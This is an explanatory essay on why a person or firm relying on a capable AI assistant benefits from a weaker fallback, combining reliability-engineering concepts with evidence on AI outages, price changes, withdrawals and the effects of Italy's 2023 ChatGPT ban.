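# Redundancy, single points of failure and the value of fallback channels of control

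## Control channels, fallbacks and single points of failure

A single point of failure is a component whose failure alone stops a whole function. Redundancy, the usual remedy, means having more than one way to perform that function. Both ideas come from engineering, but they apply just as well to a person who relies on one very capable AI assistant for much of daily life. Such a person may use it to write letters, manage money, fix software and deal with officials. Having no alternative becomes a problem if the assistant fails, becomes unaffordable or disappears, though there may seem little reason to keep one while the assistant works. Reliability engineering, supply-chain research and portfolio theory all bear on whether a weaker alternative is worth keeping as a fallback.

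### The terms

A control channel is any means by which a person's choices change outcomes. Examples include an AI assistant, a second provider's assistant, a program on a laptop, a neighbour who knows tax law and the person's own ability to fill in a form. A weather forecast is not a control channel, because it informs choices but does not carry them out.

A dominant channel can do everything a person's other channels can do, and more. For many people, a smartphone is dominant over an old button phone because it makes the same calls, sends the same texts and does much else. A fallback channel is one that someone keeps for use after losing the dominant one, such as an old phone kept charged in case the smartphone breaks. Fallbacks are usually less capable, because people would already be using them if they were equally good.

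The International Electrotechnical Commission, which sets standards for electrical engineering, defines redundancy in its online vocabulary as "provision of more than one means for performing a function" (Electropedia, *redundancy*, 2015). The means can be deliberately different, and often should be. A spare house key, which is redundancy by duplication, helps if the owner loses the first key but not if the lock jams. A back door helps with a jammed lock. Electropedia's *diverse redundancy* (2015) describes this second kind, in which different designs or resources make it less likely that one cause stops everything. A tool is redundant only with respect to a particular function. For example, an old phone can back up a smartphone for calls but not for maps.

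In a handbook of safety terms, NASA (2018) defines a single point of failure as an independent element of a system, "hardware, software, or human", whose failure would cause the loss of the objective, the hardware or the crew. Many everyday single points of failure are people, such as the one member of a household who knows the password to the bank account, or the one employee who understands the payroll.

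In *System Resilience*, an article in a reference work for systems engineers, Brtis, Cureton and colleagues report a working definition of resilience: "the ability to provide required capability when facing adversity". They include avoiding trouble as well as withstanding it and recovering from it. A narrower sense is more useful for a person with several channels, so resilience here means how much of a function survives the loss of a channel and how fast the rest comes back. A household with a gas stove, for example, can still cook during a power cut, unlike one with only an electric stove. Avoiding trouble comes under availability, the fraction of time a channel works when someone tries to use it. A household that depends on electricity for everything has low resilience even if the supply almost never fails, though people often mistake such high availability for resilience.

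### Assistant A and fallback B

In an invented example, a person has two channels of control, an excellent assistant A and a modest fallback B. Each can bring about some number of distinct outcomes in a day, and the value of a day with each is measured in arbitrary units, which could stand for money or hours saved.

| | Distinct outcomes within reach | Worth per day | Share of days unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|
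| Assistant A | 1,024 | 100 | 2% |
| Fallback B | 8, all among A's 1,024 | 30 | 5% |
| Neither | 1: things stay as they are | 1 | – |

B has eight outcomes, less than 1% as many as A, yet a day with B is worth 30% of a day with A. That is plausible if the eight are the ones the person needs most, such as paying the rent or refilling a prescription. A is missing on about seven days a year and B on about eighteen. How often both are missing at once cannot be worked out from these figures alone, because it depends on whether one cause can stop both.

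On any day when A works, the person uses A and B sits idle. The two channels together still reach 1,024 outcomes, and the day is still worth 100. Adding B does not raise empowerment, a measure from information theory of how much control an agent's actions give it over later states of the world. B may also take money or practice time to keep. A does everything B does, only better, so on such a day the person loses nothing by having given B up.

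### Capability and resilience

B looks pointless only in figures that measure capability, which is what a channel can do while it works. On a day without A, the person who kept B still has 30 units, a drop of 70, while the person who gave it up has 1, a drop of 99. The candidate measures that Brtis and colleagues list include the maximum depth of an outage and the fall in capability as a system loses its contributing assets one after another. B has value by either measure, although it adds nothing on the best day.

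B is only a partial remedy, though. It makes A redundant for eight outcomes, but A remains a single point of failure for the other 1,016.

Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, makes a closely related distinction for banks and other regulated firms. One body of rules covers whether an AI system is fit to rely on, meaning that it is accurate, fair, documented and properly overseen. Another covers whether the service continues after the system stops. Shelby argues that a firm can fully satisfy the first and still have a critical service that depends on one outside provider, with no rehearsed way to continue. Trustworthiness is not quite the same as capability, but both describe the system while it runs, so neither shows what would happen to the service if the system stopped.

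Shelby sorts a firm's dependencies by what remains after it loses a model or provider. A dependency is substitutable if the firm could adopt another model or provider with acceptable effort and in acceptable time. It is degradable if the service could drop to a reduced path, perhaps a manual one, and stay within the disruption the firm has decided it can tolerate. It is irreducible if no workable fallback exists. In these terms, a person with A alone has an irreducible dependency, and keeping B makes it degradable if the person can tolerate the lower output. B is therefore a fallback for someone who can get by on 25 units a day but not for someone who needs 40. A second assistant as good as A, from an unconnected provider, would make the dependency substitutable. The scheme is conceptual and Shelby illustrates it with stylised examples, so it doesn't show how many firms fall into each class.

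*Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) proposes a way to measure how much worse a fallback is. For each model it uses, a firm would name the next-best models from a different provider and record the gap in Elo points, a rating scale borrowed from chess. In the example, the equivalent gap is 70 units. This is a sensible way to measure the loss in performance, but it assumes that both models are working, and a small gap doesn't help if the fallback is down too.

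People can rely on AI so heavily that they have no fallback. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) includes a scale for how heavily a user depends on an AI system. At the most severe level, the user cannot function without the AI, is extremely distressed when it is unavailable, and refuses or dismisses every other source of help. Much of this concerns emotional support rather than getting tasks done, but the scale still grades dependence by what the user has left without the AI, regardless of the quality of its answers.

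### Three kinds of loss

A person can lose a control channel through an outage, a price rise or a withdrawal. These differ in how long they last, how much warning there is and whether they are deliberate.

An outage is temporary, usually lasting minutes, hours or at worst days. It comes without warning, and as a rule nobody chose it. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were all down at once (Schoon, 2026, *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are all down in confirmed outages*).

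A price rise puts the channel out of the person's reach even though it still works. The provider sets the price and normally announces it, and the person decides whether to keep paying. The higher price can last indefinitely. Whether it is too high depends on the alternatives. If B is free, A adds 70 units a day over B, so a rational user gives up A once it costs more than 70. Without B, A adds 99, so the same user would pay up to 99. At a price of 80, the person with B switches and keeps 30 units a day, while the person without B pays and keeps 20. B therefore has some value even in a year when A never fails. Tighter usage limits at an unchanged price have much the same effect, since the same money buys less.

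A withdrawal is a lasting loss of access that a provider, a government or another party with the power to end access has decided on. In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) collected 30 cases from February 2023 to May 2026 in which a platform altered or ended an AI companion, a chatbot that people use for friendship or emotional support. Withdrawal was the most common type, with 11 cases. In eight of them the whole service stopped, and in three the platform continued but a single character or model disappeared. Six withdrawals had commercial or organisational reasons, five had safety or regulatory reasons and one had a product development reason (one case had two reasons). The count probably overstates how common withdrawal is relative to milder changes, because the researchers required evidence of user complaints to include a milder change but not a complete loss of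 access. Some withdrawals were decisions only in a loose sense. For example, the company behind Moxie, a companion robot, shut down after a funding round collapsed.

Withdrawals vary most in how much warning they give. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets a minimum of 60 days' notice before the company retires a publicly released model. DigitalOcean, a cloud company that hosts other firms' models, gives 14 days. These retirements are mild withdrawals because a newer model is normally available. A ban or a bankruptcy may give no notice. Someone with no fallback has only the notice period to find one and learn to use it.

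The sensible response to losing a tool depends on how long the loss will last. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a small study in which ten frequent users in South Korea were asked to go four consecutive working days without large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. The participants turned to search engines, other people and their own skills. They worked more slowly, settled for rougher writing and put some tasks off. One told the researchers that it was time to start on the postponed tasks now that the study was over. Waiting is reasonable when a loss has a known end date, but after a permanent withdrawal those tasks would stay undone.

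The study probably understates even the short-run damage. The participants had agreed to the break in advance, and one said that a coding assignment during those four days would have been reason enough to decline. The diaries therefore probably leave out the tasks for which people most needed AI.

The person would notice all three kinds of loss. Shelby argues that the characteristic failure of AI systems is harder to notice, because answers keep arriving on time and in the right format while their quality declines. The example of A and B treats each channel as either working or not, so it leaves out this kind of failure.

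### Why counting tools does not settle it

Someone with two tools is not necessarily safer than someone with one, so getting another tool may not help a person who is worried about A. Two short cases show why.

Suppose someone subscribes to a writing app and a research app from different companies, but both apps rely on the same underlying model. If the model's provider has an outage or withdraws the model, both apps stop working, so neither can serve as a backup for the other. *Safety Critical Systems Can't Have Single Points of Failure* (2014) gives the mechanical example of two aircraft engines that share one fuel pump, whose failure can stop both. Shelby describes a firm whose customer-service assistant, internal productivity tools and document analysis all depend on a single outside model provider. None of these uses need be critical on its own, so the firm can see its full exposure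 only by considering them together. App makers can also lose access to a model, as Janitor AI, a companion platform among the cases collected by Do and colleagues, did because of the upstream provider's terms.

A second app that runs on the same model protects against trouble with the first app's maker or with the way the person reaches it. When the companion service SpicyChat lost its iPhone app, users could still reach the same companions through the web. A second app does not protect against losing the model, because both apps depend on it.

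A bookkeeper might use one AI app for the accounts and do one month's books by hand every quarter to stay in practice. Counting apps gives this bookkeeper a score of one, half that of the person in the other case. But when the app stops, the bookkeeper can carry on, slowly and with fewer reports, at something like B's 30 units. Manual skill is easy to leave out of such a count because it isn't a subscription. People may also avoid relying on human skill while software is available. One participant in the study by Oh and colleagues preferred switching from ChatGPT to Grok over asking another person, yet when neither service was an option, two participants found human help better than the AI help they had been getting.

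The manual method is a channel only because the bookkeeper has spent hours practising it. Shelby's example of a degradable dependency is a firm that runs an AI assistant for customers and keeps a staffed contact centre able to take over the whole load. If the firm cuts back the centre to save money, it may be left with what Shelby calls a "fictional" fallback, which stays in the written plan long after the people who could carry it out have left.

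## How access to an AI provider is lost

The value of a fallback depends first on how often the main channel is unavailable and for how long. There is now a fair amount of evidence on this for the large AI assistants, though much of it comes from the providers or from annoyed users.

### Outages

Ookla runs Downdetector, a website where people report that a service isn't working for them. According to IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla*, an account on an engineering society's blog, the company analysed US reports from 1 January 2025 to 16 April 2026. It counted "high-signal disruption days", on which a service drew more than ten times its own median daily number of reports. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot had six such days between them in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, Gemini for seven, Copilot for three and ChatGPT for two.

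User reports do not measure uptime, as nocode.tech's *User-Reported AI Disruptions Surged 8.5× in a Year* points out, and a growing service passes the disruption threshold more easily. Claude's 39 disruption days out of 90 therefore don't show that it was barely usable on those days. Ookla took each median over the whole period, and Claude drew almost no reports in early 2025, according to ictbusiness.biz's *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*. If a service gets 20 reports on a typical day and its user base grows twelvefold late in the period, an ordinary day then brings 240 reports and counts as a disruption day, although the service is no worse for anyone. ChatGPT already had a huge audience, so its threshold was much higher. It had some of the largest spikes in the data, yet only two of its days in early 2026 passed the threshold.

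User growth probably isn't the whole explanation. Reports about Claude averaged 2,830 a day in March 2026, three times the February figure, and user numbers seldom triple in a month. Anthropic itself reported about 99.05% availability for Claude's API, the connection through which other software uses the model, over the 90 days to late April (Uptime Institute, 2026). That amounts to roughly 20 lost hours, which is bad by the usual standards of business software. Still, the 20 lost hours and the 39 alarming days come from largely overlapping periods.

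Availability had improved by September. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* used the providers' status pages to report 90-day uptime of 99.64% for ChatGPT, or just under eight hours of downtime, and 99.4% for the Claude app, or about 13 hours. Claude's API was up 99.5% of the time, with about half the downtime of the spring. Over a full year, the two apps' rates would mean about 32 and 53 hours of downtime. Assistant A in the earlier example is unavailable 2% of the time, or 175 hours a year, which is three to six times as much. The official figures may understate downtime, because the companies keep the pages themselves and average over all models and types of customer. During the overlapping outages of 3 September, user complaints rose before the official entries appeared.

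Average availability also doesn't show who loses access or when. On 20 April 2026, an OpenAI disruption lasting about an hour and forty minutes hit South America, India and Europe hardest (OpenAI, 2026). It began at 7:18 in the morning in California, which is late morning in São Paulo and late afternoon in Berlin. Some users could not log in to ChatGPT or Codex, the company's coding tool. They lost access in the middle of a working day, but the outage barely changed the quarterly availability percentage.

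Even so, outages alone are a weak reason to keep fallback B. At the September rate for the Claude app, a person would lose about 2.2 days of A a year. On each of those days, B is worth 29 units more than having nothing, so it would save at most about 64 units a year, which is less than the value of one day with A. B would be worth more to someone who loses access just before a deadline. For most people, the stronger reasons to keep a fallback must come from longer losses of access.

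### Prices and usage limits

GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, sells an AI coding assistant called Copilot. Subscribers used to get a monthly allowance of "premium requests", and a quick question could use up as much of it as a session in which the assistant worked alone for hours. Since 1 June 2026 they have paid by the token, a fragment of text that the model reads or writes. *GitHub Copilot to Move to Usage-Based Pricing in June* (Foley, 2026) reports that GitHub announced the change on 27 April, giving users five weeks' notice.

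GitHub (2026) stressed that plan prices did not change. The Pro plan still costs $10 a month and now includes $10 of credit. How much the credit covers depends on how the subscriber works. The table below shows a budget with invented costs for a programmer whose old allowance covered every item listed.

| Use | Times a month | Cost each | Cost a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick question | 100 | $0.02 | $2 |
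| Bug fix | 10 | $0.30 | $3 |
| Long session | 5 | $3.00 | $15 |
| Total | 115 | | $20 |

The programmer now has $10 of credit for $20 of work. The questions and bug fixes use $5 of it, and the remaining $5 is enough for one long session. The programmer has to drop the other four sessions or buy another $10 of credit, which would double the bill. Nothing has broken, and the assistant can still do everything it could do in May.

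People rarely spend a budget in order of priority, which makes matters worse. If the programmer runs three long sessions in the first week, $1 remains for the rest of the month, enough for three bug fixes or 50 quick questions.

GitHub also removed a fallback. Until June, subscribers who had used up their allowance could continue with a cheaper model. Now they have to pay more or wait for the next month's credit, although the automatic suggestions that appear while typing are still included. The cheaper model worked as a fallback when the allowance ran out, but GitHub controlled both the model and the prices, and it withdrew the model in the same announcement that changed the pricing.

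For June, July and August, GitHub gave existing business customers $30 of credit per user on its $19 plan, and $70 on its $39 plan for larger enterprises. Under the announced terms, companies faced a second change in September, when the credit fell to the price of the plan. The same payment then bought 37% less on the $19 plan and 44% less on the $39 plan. A firm that had come to rely on the summer credit would have had to pay more or cut back its use.

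GitHub's reasons for changing its billing are reasonable. It had been absorbing much of the cost of long sessions, and a subscriber who asks only quick questions loses nothing. Heavy users lose out, and they are also likely to depend on the tool most. A budget can also run out without a change in billing. The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* reports that Uber used up its AI budget in four months.

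### Withdrawals

In 2026 the US military ended its own access to Claude after a dispute over contract terms. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company's terms barred using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute from the court's opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and on 26 February the company refused. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk in the department's systems. On 6 March the department's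 chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed as soon as practical and within 180 days.

Anthropic went to two courts because the department had relied on two legal designations. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one of them unlawful. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other, under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. The exclusion from military contracts therefore stands (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic said it disagreed with the ruling and was considering further review.

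Defence contractors lost access to Claude for Pentagon work because their own government ended it, while the provider was suing to keep the business. People who worry about losing an AI provider usually imagine that the provider, or perhaps a foreign government, will cut them off. An engineer at one of these contractors had no part in the dispute and could not have settled it by paying more or behaving differently.

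The 180-day notice was longer than GitHub's five weeks, but it was hard to use. Counted from 6 March, it ended on 2 September, between the ruling in Anthropic's favour and the one against it. A contractor that waited for the courts would have run out of time with the question still open. The order restricts contractors only in their work for the Pentagon, but its effects may spread further. After the September ruling, lawyers advised contractors to assess whether to give up Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

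A second provider would have helped, since the determination concerned only Anthropic. One with similar terms of use would have helped less, because Hegseth's January instruction covered the department's AI contracts in general.

Companies also withdraw a model from some customers while still serving it to others. According to vibecodehq's *GitHub Copilot Is Replacing Premium Requests with AI Credits on June 1*, the Copilot changes of spring 2026 removed Opus, a line of large Anthropic models, from the $10 plan. Subscribers on that plan who relied on Opus could get it back only by paying for it some other way.

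A regulator can cut off a whole country's access to an AI provider. On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and it lifted the block about four weeks later. The block gave economists a rare chance to study a large number of people who lost an AI tool overnight through no choice of their own.

### What people do when access stops

The studies of Italy's ChatGPT ban mostly use GitHub, where much of programmers' activity is public and time-stamped. They compare how activity changed among programmers in Italy and in nearby countries where ChatGPT still worked. If activity in Italy fell relative to the other countries over the same days, the ban is the likely cause.

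*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), published within three weeks of Italy's ban on ChatGPT, tracked more than 8,000 GitHub users. It looked at whether they published releases, which are finished versions of a program for others to install. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of a release fell by about half on the first two business days of the ban and then recovered. This result is fragile because releases are rare, other measures of output showed no significant change, and users without a listed organisation showed no effect.

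The same economists later replaced that paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which compared the work of over 36,000 users in the four working days before the ban and the four after it. Experienced programmers produced about as much as before, though they did slightly less routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce some output on the first two business days of the ban, and the quality of their work rose. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's mistakes had taken up more of beginners' time than its help saved.

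Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion about beginners. They tracked 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for eight weeks before the ban, four during it and four after. Output, measured as new projects, code changes and proposed contributions, fell by 6.4% in Italy during the ban, though statistical error means the true fall could be anywhere from about 2% to 10%. The fall was largest among less experienced developers, and output was back to normal in the four weeks after the ban.

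The disagreement over beginners is hard to resolve because the studies measured different things. Kreitmeir and Raschky measured whether a user did anything on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues measured how much each user did in a week. They could both be right if beginners were active on more days but finished less. The amount of work is the better measure of the effect of losing a tool, and four weeks of data are more informative than four days. Both points favour the 6.4% figure, but with some caution, because output was clearly lower in the first week of the ban, close to normal in the second and third, and lower again in the fourth, which is an odd pattern if people were steadily adapting.

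The figure is also an average over people who lost very different amounts. *AI and jobs* (2025), a research review, lists the problems with the 36,000-user study: the ban was short, some developers may never have used ChatGPT, and others might have got round the block. Most of this applies to the larger study too. If only one Italian developer in four had been using ChatGPT, for example, a 6.4% average drop would mean a drop of about 26% among those who had.

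Evasion was common enough to show up in search and network data. A VPN, or virtual private network, makes a user appear to be in another country. On the first working day of the ban, Italian searches for VPNs were 52 percentage points higher on Google's index than estimated for a day without the ban. Use of Tor bridges, which disguise a connection more thoroughly, rose by about 9% over the week. Kreitmeir and Raschky thought at the time that releases fell briefly only because people were spending time getting round the block.

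There is less evidence that people switched to another tool. Kreitmeir and Raschky wrote that Claude and Google's Bard were still accessible during the ban, but Bonabi and colleagues checked the launch dates and found that neither had launched in Europe yet. The second account seems better supported. Copilot worked in Italy throughout. If programmers had switched to it, output should have fallen less in the programming languages it supported well. Output fell 5.2% in projects that used those languages and 8.5% in others, a difference small enough to be chance. Bonabi and colleagues reasonably took this as evidence against large-scale switching, but the test could easily have missed a modest amount.

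When Italy blocked ChatGPT, the best-documented alternative was to keep using it through a VPN. A VPN doesn't help when the provider's servers are down or the company has closed, so the quick recovery in Italy is limited evidence of what would happen in those cases.

Outages are a cleaner test because nobody can get round them. *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) examines eight major ChatGPT outages that fell within US stock-market hours between February and August 2023. The outages lasted about two hours on average, and trading volume fell by roughly 10%, according to Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market*. The drop appeared only after about half an hour, evidently because investors were using ChatGPT to digest information rather than to place orders, and could carry on for a while with what they already knew. Consistent with this, the fall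 was steeper for companies that had released news that day. It was also larger among professional investors than among private ones. Professionals have more money and staff to fall back on, but they did not make up for the loss of ChatGPT within two hours.

*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) examines only private investors, over 21 full ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024. For each stock, it compares every five-minute interval of an outage with the same minutes on the five preceding trading days. Private investors' trading volume fell by 5.6% and their number of trades by 6.3%. The data cannot show whether anyone switched to another AI tool, so the effect of losing all such tools at once could be larger. The drop in trading also had a benefit, since share prices moved about 9% less during the outages. The paper argues that ChatGPT had been pushing many private investors towards the same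 trades.

Financial analysts' forecasts are a better measure of work quality than trading volume, because they can be checked against events. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025) found that the Italian ban made analysts' forecasts less accurate. The negative effects were greater among analysts whose earlier reports appeared to have been written with AI's help, as one would expect if losing the tool was the cause.

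None of these studies measures effort very well. Someone who loses a tool can keep output steady by working longer. One participant in the study by Oh and colleagues had to rearrange her schedule or work overtime when finding materials took longer than expected. Kreitmeir and Raschky checked whether Italian programmers' activity had spread into other hours of the day and found no change, but their check covered only a few days.

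All the outages and the ban also date from 2023 and 2024, when people had used these tools for two years at most. Programmers seem to depend on them far more now. In February 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to repeat an experiment in which developers did some tasks with AI and some without. The Next Web reports that it could not, because developers refused to work without AI even for a limited number of tasks. A ban today would probably reduce such developers' output by much more than 6.4% at first, though they would have more rival assistants to turn to than the Italians had in 2023.

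## Redundancy: how much reliability a second channel adds

How much B helps on days when A is missing depends on how often each channel works and how the two are arranged. Reliability engineers start from two basic arrangements. Components are in series if all of them have to work, like an oven and its electricity supply. They are in parallel if one is enough, like the front and back doors of a house.

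### Series and parallel

Someone who reaches A through a home internet connection depends on two components in series. If the connection works on 99% of days and A on 98%, both work on 0.99 × 0.98 of days, or about 97%. Availabilities in series multiply, so a chain of ten components that each work 99% of the time works only about 90% of the time.

When components run in parallel, their failure probabilities multiply, because the function stops only when every component is down. If two channels have availabilities p_A and p_B, at least one works for a fraction 1 − (1 − p_A)(1 − p_B) of the time. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *ETL 1110-2-560* (2001), a technical letter on reliability, gives this formula. A is down on 2% of days and B on 5%, so both are down on 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.1%, of days. Adding B therefore cuts the time with no channel from about 7.3 days a year with A alone to about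 0.37 days, or roughly nine hours.

B does this even though it is less reliable than A. It removes a share of A's downtime equal to its own availability, which here is 95%. A fallback that worked only 80% of the time would still remove 80% of A's downtime.

Both formulas assume independent failures, meaning that one component's failure makes another's no more or less likely. If B is down whenever A is, adding B as a backup does not improve reliability.

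### Cut sets

A minimal cut set is a set of components whose joint failure stops the function, though the function survives if any one of them keeps working. A minimal cut set of size one is a single point of failure, as IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis* points out. The table below applies this to a task that either channel can do, such as paying the rent, and includes a case in which the person reaches both channels through one login that works on 98% of days.

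| Arrangement | Minimal cut sets | Days a year with no channel |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | {A} | 7.3 |
| A and B, reached separately | {A, B} | 0.37 |
| A and B behind one login | {login}, {A, B} | 7.7 |

The login is in series with the pair, so it removes nearly all the reliability the second channel added. Making A and B perfect would now prevent only about a third of a day of downtime a year. B is still useful to someone who can't avoid the login, since A alone behind it would be unavailable for 14.5 days a year. But someone who had separate access to both channels and moved them behind one login for convenience would have about as much downtime as with A alone.

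Most logins work more than 98% of the time. But even a shared login that works 99.9% of the time would double the pair's downtime. A shared network link has the same effect, as does a phone that receives the security codes for both accounts.

### Active and standby redundancy

In standby redundancy, one unit works while another sits idle, and a manual or automatic switch brings in the second when the first fails (the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers describes both kinds of switch). An old phone kept in a drawer is a standby. In active redundancy, both units run all the time, as when someone divides each day's work between two assistants. An active second channel costs more to run, but its user soon notices if it stops working, whereas a standby can fail unnoticed.

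The second channel helps only if the changeover succeeds. The U.S. Department of Defense's *MIL-HDBK-338B*, a reliability handbook, defines coverage as the probability that, after a failure, the system detects it, isolates it and reconfigures around it. Suppose the person with A and B notices 90% of A's failures and switches to B, but misses the rest because A keeps giving answers that are wrong. That person then has no working channel for 1.06 days a year instead of 0.37.

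Low coverage can make two active channels worse than one. In the handbook's example, an uncovered failure of either channel stops the whole control system. Two channels fail twice as often as one, so adding the second helps only if the system catches enough of the failures. If both channels have the same constant failure rate and nobody repairs them, the break-even coverage is one half, and below that the pair fails sooner on average than a single channel would. Two assistants that can both edit the same accounts file pose a similar risk, because an unnoticed mistake by either can spoil it. A standby assistant that gets access to the file only when it takes over can't do this damage before then.

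### Degraded service

The formulas so far treat a function as either up or down, so they count a day on B as equal to a day on A. In the example, B is the only working channel on about 6.9 days a year. On those days it adds 29 units a day compared with having no working channel, or about 201 units a year. That is worth two days of A, whereas the formulas count it as 6.9.

Multistate models allow for degraded service. In *The Importance of an Item in a Multistate System*, Dharmadhikari and Naik-Nimbalkar assign a utility to each working state and judge components by their effect on expected utility. The right utilities depend on the person, since a day on B is nearly as good as a day on A for someone who has to pay the rent today and can put off everything else.

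### The engineering case against a fallback

Birnbaum importance, proposed by the mathematician Z. W. Birnbaum, is the change in a system's reliability per unit change in one component's reliability, with everything else held constant. If h is the system's reliability and p_i is the reliability of component i, the component's importance is the partial derivative ∂h/∂p_i. Rausand explains in *Component Importance* that, for independent components, this equals the probability that the component is critical, meaning that the system works if the component works and fails if the component fails.

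For two channels in parallel, h = p_A + p_B − p_A p_B. The derivative with respect to p_B, called B's importance, is 1 − p_A, which is A's failure probability, because B is critical only when A is down. In the example, B's importance is 0.02, so raising B's availability from 95% to 96% prevents less than two hours of downtime a year. The same one-point improvement in A prevents more than four. In the lecture notes *TPK4120*, Vatn (2021) concludes that, in general, the way to improve a parallel structure is to improve its best component.

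B's importance therefore shrinks as A gets better. The table assumes that B stays at 95%.

| A's availability | Hours a year without A | Hours B covers |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 175 | 166 |
| 99.4% | 53 | 50 |
| 99.9% | 8.8 | 8.3 |
| 99.99% | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The strongest engineering argument against keeping a fallback is that it becomes less valuable as the main channel becomes more reliable. If the provider raises A's availability to 99.9%, B is worth about 10 units a year, a tenth of what A provides in a day. Keeping B still takes as much money or practice as before, so at some point a sensible person gives it up.

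The number of hours a year with no channel is a better guide to B's value than risk achievement worth, another measure in Rausand's slides. Risk achievement worth is the factor by which a system's unavailability rises when one component has failed or is missing. Without B, the time with no channel is 1/(1 − p_B) times as long, or 20 times, however good A becomes. But when A is available 99.99% of the time, that is an increase from a few minutes a year to less than an hour.

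The argument assumes that every lost hour costs the same. Vatn likewise multiplies a component's hours of downtime by a fixed cost per hour. That is reasonable for a factory that loses the same output in each hour it is stopped. It is less reasonable for a person, who can put off a letter until tomorrow without harm but can't put off the rent for two months.

Average availability also doesn't show how long each failure lasts. A is available 98% of the time if it fails for one day about seven times a year, or if it fails once a decade for 73 days. The formulas give B the same importance in both cases. In the second, though, B reduces 73 consecutive days without a working channel to about four scattered days, provided that its own failures are short and independent of A's. If long losses do more harm per day than short ones, B is worth much more in the second case. Supply-chain researchers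 have studied such long disruptions in detail.

p_A also has to include withdrawals, which a provider's uptime figures normally leave out. Suppose A's official availability is 99.9%, but there is also a 2% chance each year that the person loses access to it for six months. A's true failure probability is then about 1.1%, and B is eleven times as important as the official figure implies. Nobody knows the right number to use in place of 2%, so this calculation can't be precise. But leaving withdrawals out amounts to using zero, which the experience of the Pentagon's contractors shows is wrong.

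Vatn's advice to improve the best component is also meant for someone who can choose which component to improve. A subscriber can't make A more reliable, but can keep B.

### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Much of the theory of redundancy goes back to work on early computers. The mathematician John von Neumann asked how a machine could give dependable answers if each of its parts sometimes malfunctioned. His lectures on the problem, *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (von Neumann, 1952), appeared in print in 1956.

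Von Neumann's first method was to build three copies of a machine and take the majority answer. If each copy is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, at least two are wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³. Copies that are wrong 5% of the time give a wrong majority only 0.7% of the time. But the part that counts the votes can fail too. If it is wrong 1% of the time, the final answer is wrong about 1.7% of the time, and the vote-counter causes most of the errors.

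A machine that delivers its answer through one last component can't be more reliable than that component, which is a cut set of size one. Shannon (1958), in *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory*, compared this problem to the old question of who will watch the watchman, since a vote on the votes needs another unreliable counter. Von Neumann showed that repeated voting can keep errors under control if the parts are reliable enough, but the number of parts roughly triples with each step of the calculation.

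The second method had no single last component. It replaced every wire with a bundle of thousands, and read a bundle as "yes" if at least 93% of its wires were on. In one of von Neumann's examples, a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes was to run for eight hours between errors. If its parts failed once in 200 operations, each wire had to be replaced with about 14,000. Von Neumann called such designs impractical for the technology of the time.

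Moore and Shannon (1956) showed in *Reliable circuits using less reliable relays* that enough relays in the right arrangement can make a circuit as reliable as its designer likes. A relay is a switch that an electric current opens and closes. The arrangement matters because a relay can fail in two ways, by staying open when it should close or by closing when it should stay open. Suppose each happens 10% of the time. Two relays in parallel fail to close 1% of the time, but they close wrongly 19% of the time, because either one can complete the circuit. Two in series have the opposite problem. Four relays in two parallel branches, with two relays in series in each, fail to close 3.6% of the time and close wrongly 2% of the time, so they improve on a single relay in both respects.

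Control channels can also fail by acting when they shouldn't. A second assistant with permission to pay bills makes it less likely that the rent goes unpaid, but it could also send money to the wrong account. Requiring both assistants to approve each payment makes wrong payments rarer but unpaid bills more common. The simple parallel formula counts only failures to act, so it overstates the benefit of a second channel with full permissions. A fallback that can do only a few things has fewer ways to act wrongly.

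### When added safeguards backfire

The sociologist Charles Perrow, author of *Normal Accidents*, argued that redundancy sometimes makes a system less reliable. According to Wikipedia's *Redundancy (engineering)*, Perrow gave three reasons: extra devices make the system more complex, workers shirk responsibility, and managers push the system to run faster because it seems safer. Sagan (2004) raised similar objections in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, which examines whether more guards would make nuclear sites more secure.

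The parts needed to use a backup can also fail, which reduces the reliability it adds. NASA's *Active Redundancy* gives the example of the Communications Technology Satellite, which needed a transmitter tube to last two years. Engineers estimated that a single tube had an 85% chance of doing so. A second tube raised the estimate to 98%, but using it required two switches, and accounting for their possible failure lowered the estimate to 94%. The switches accounted for more than two-thirds of the remaining failure rate.

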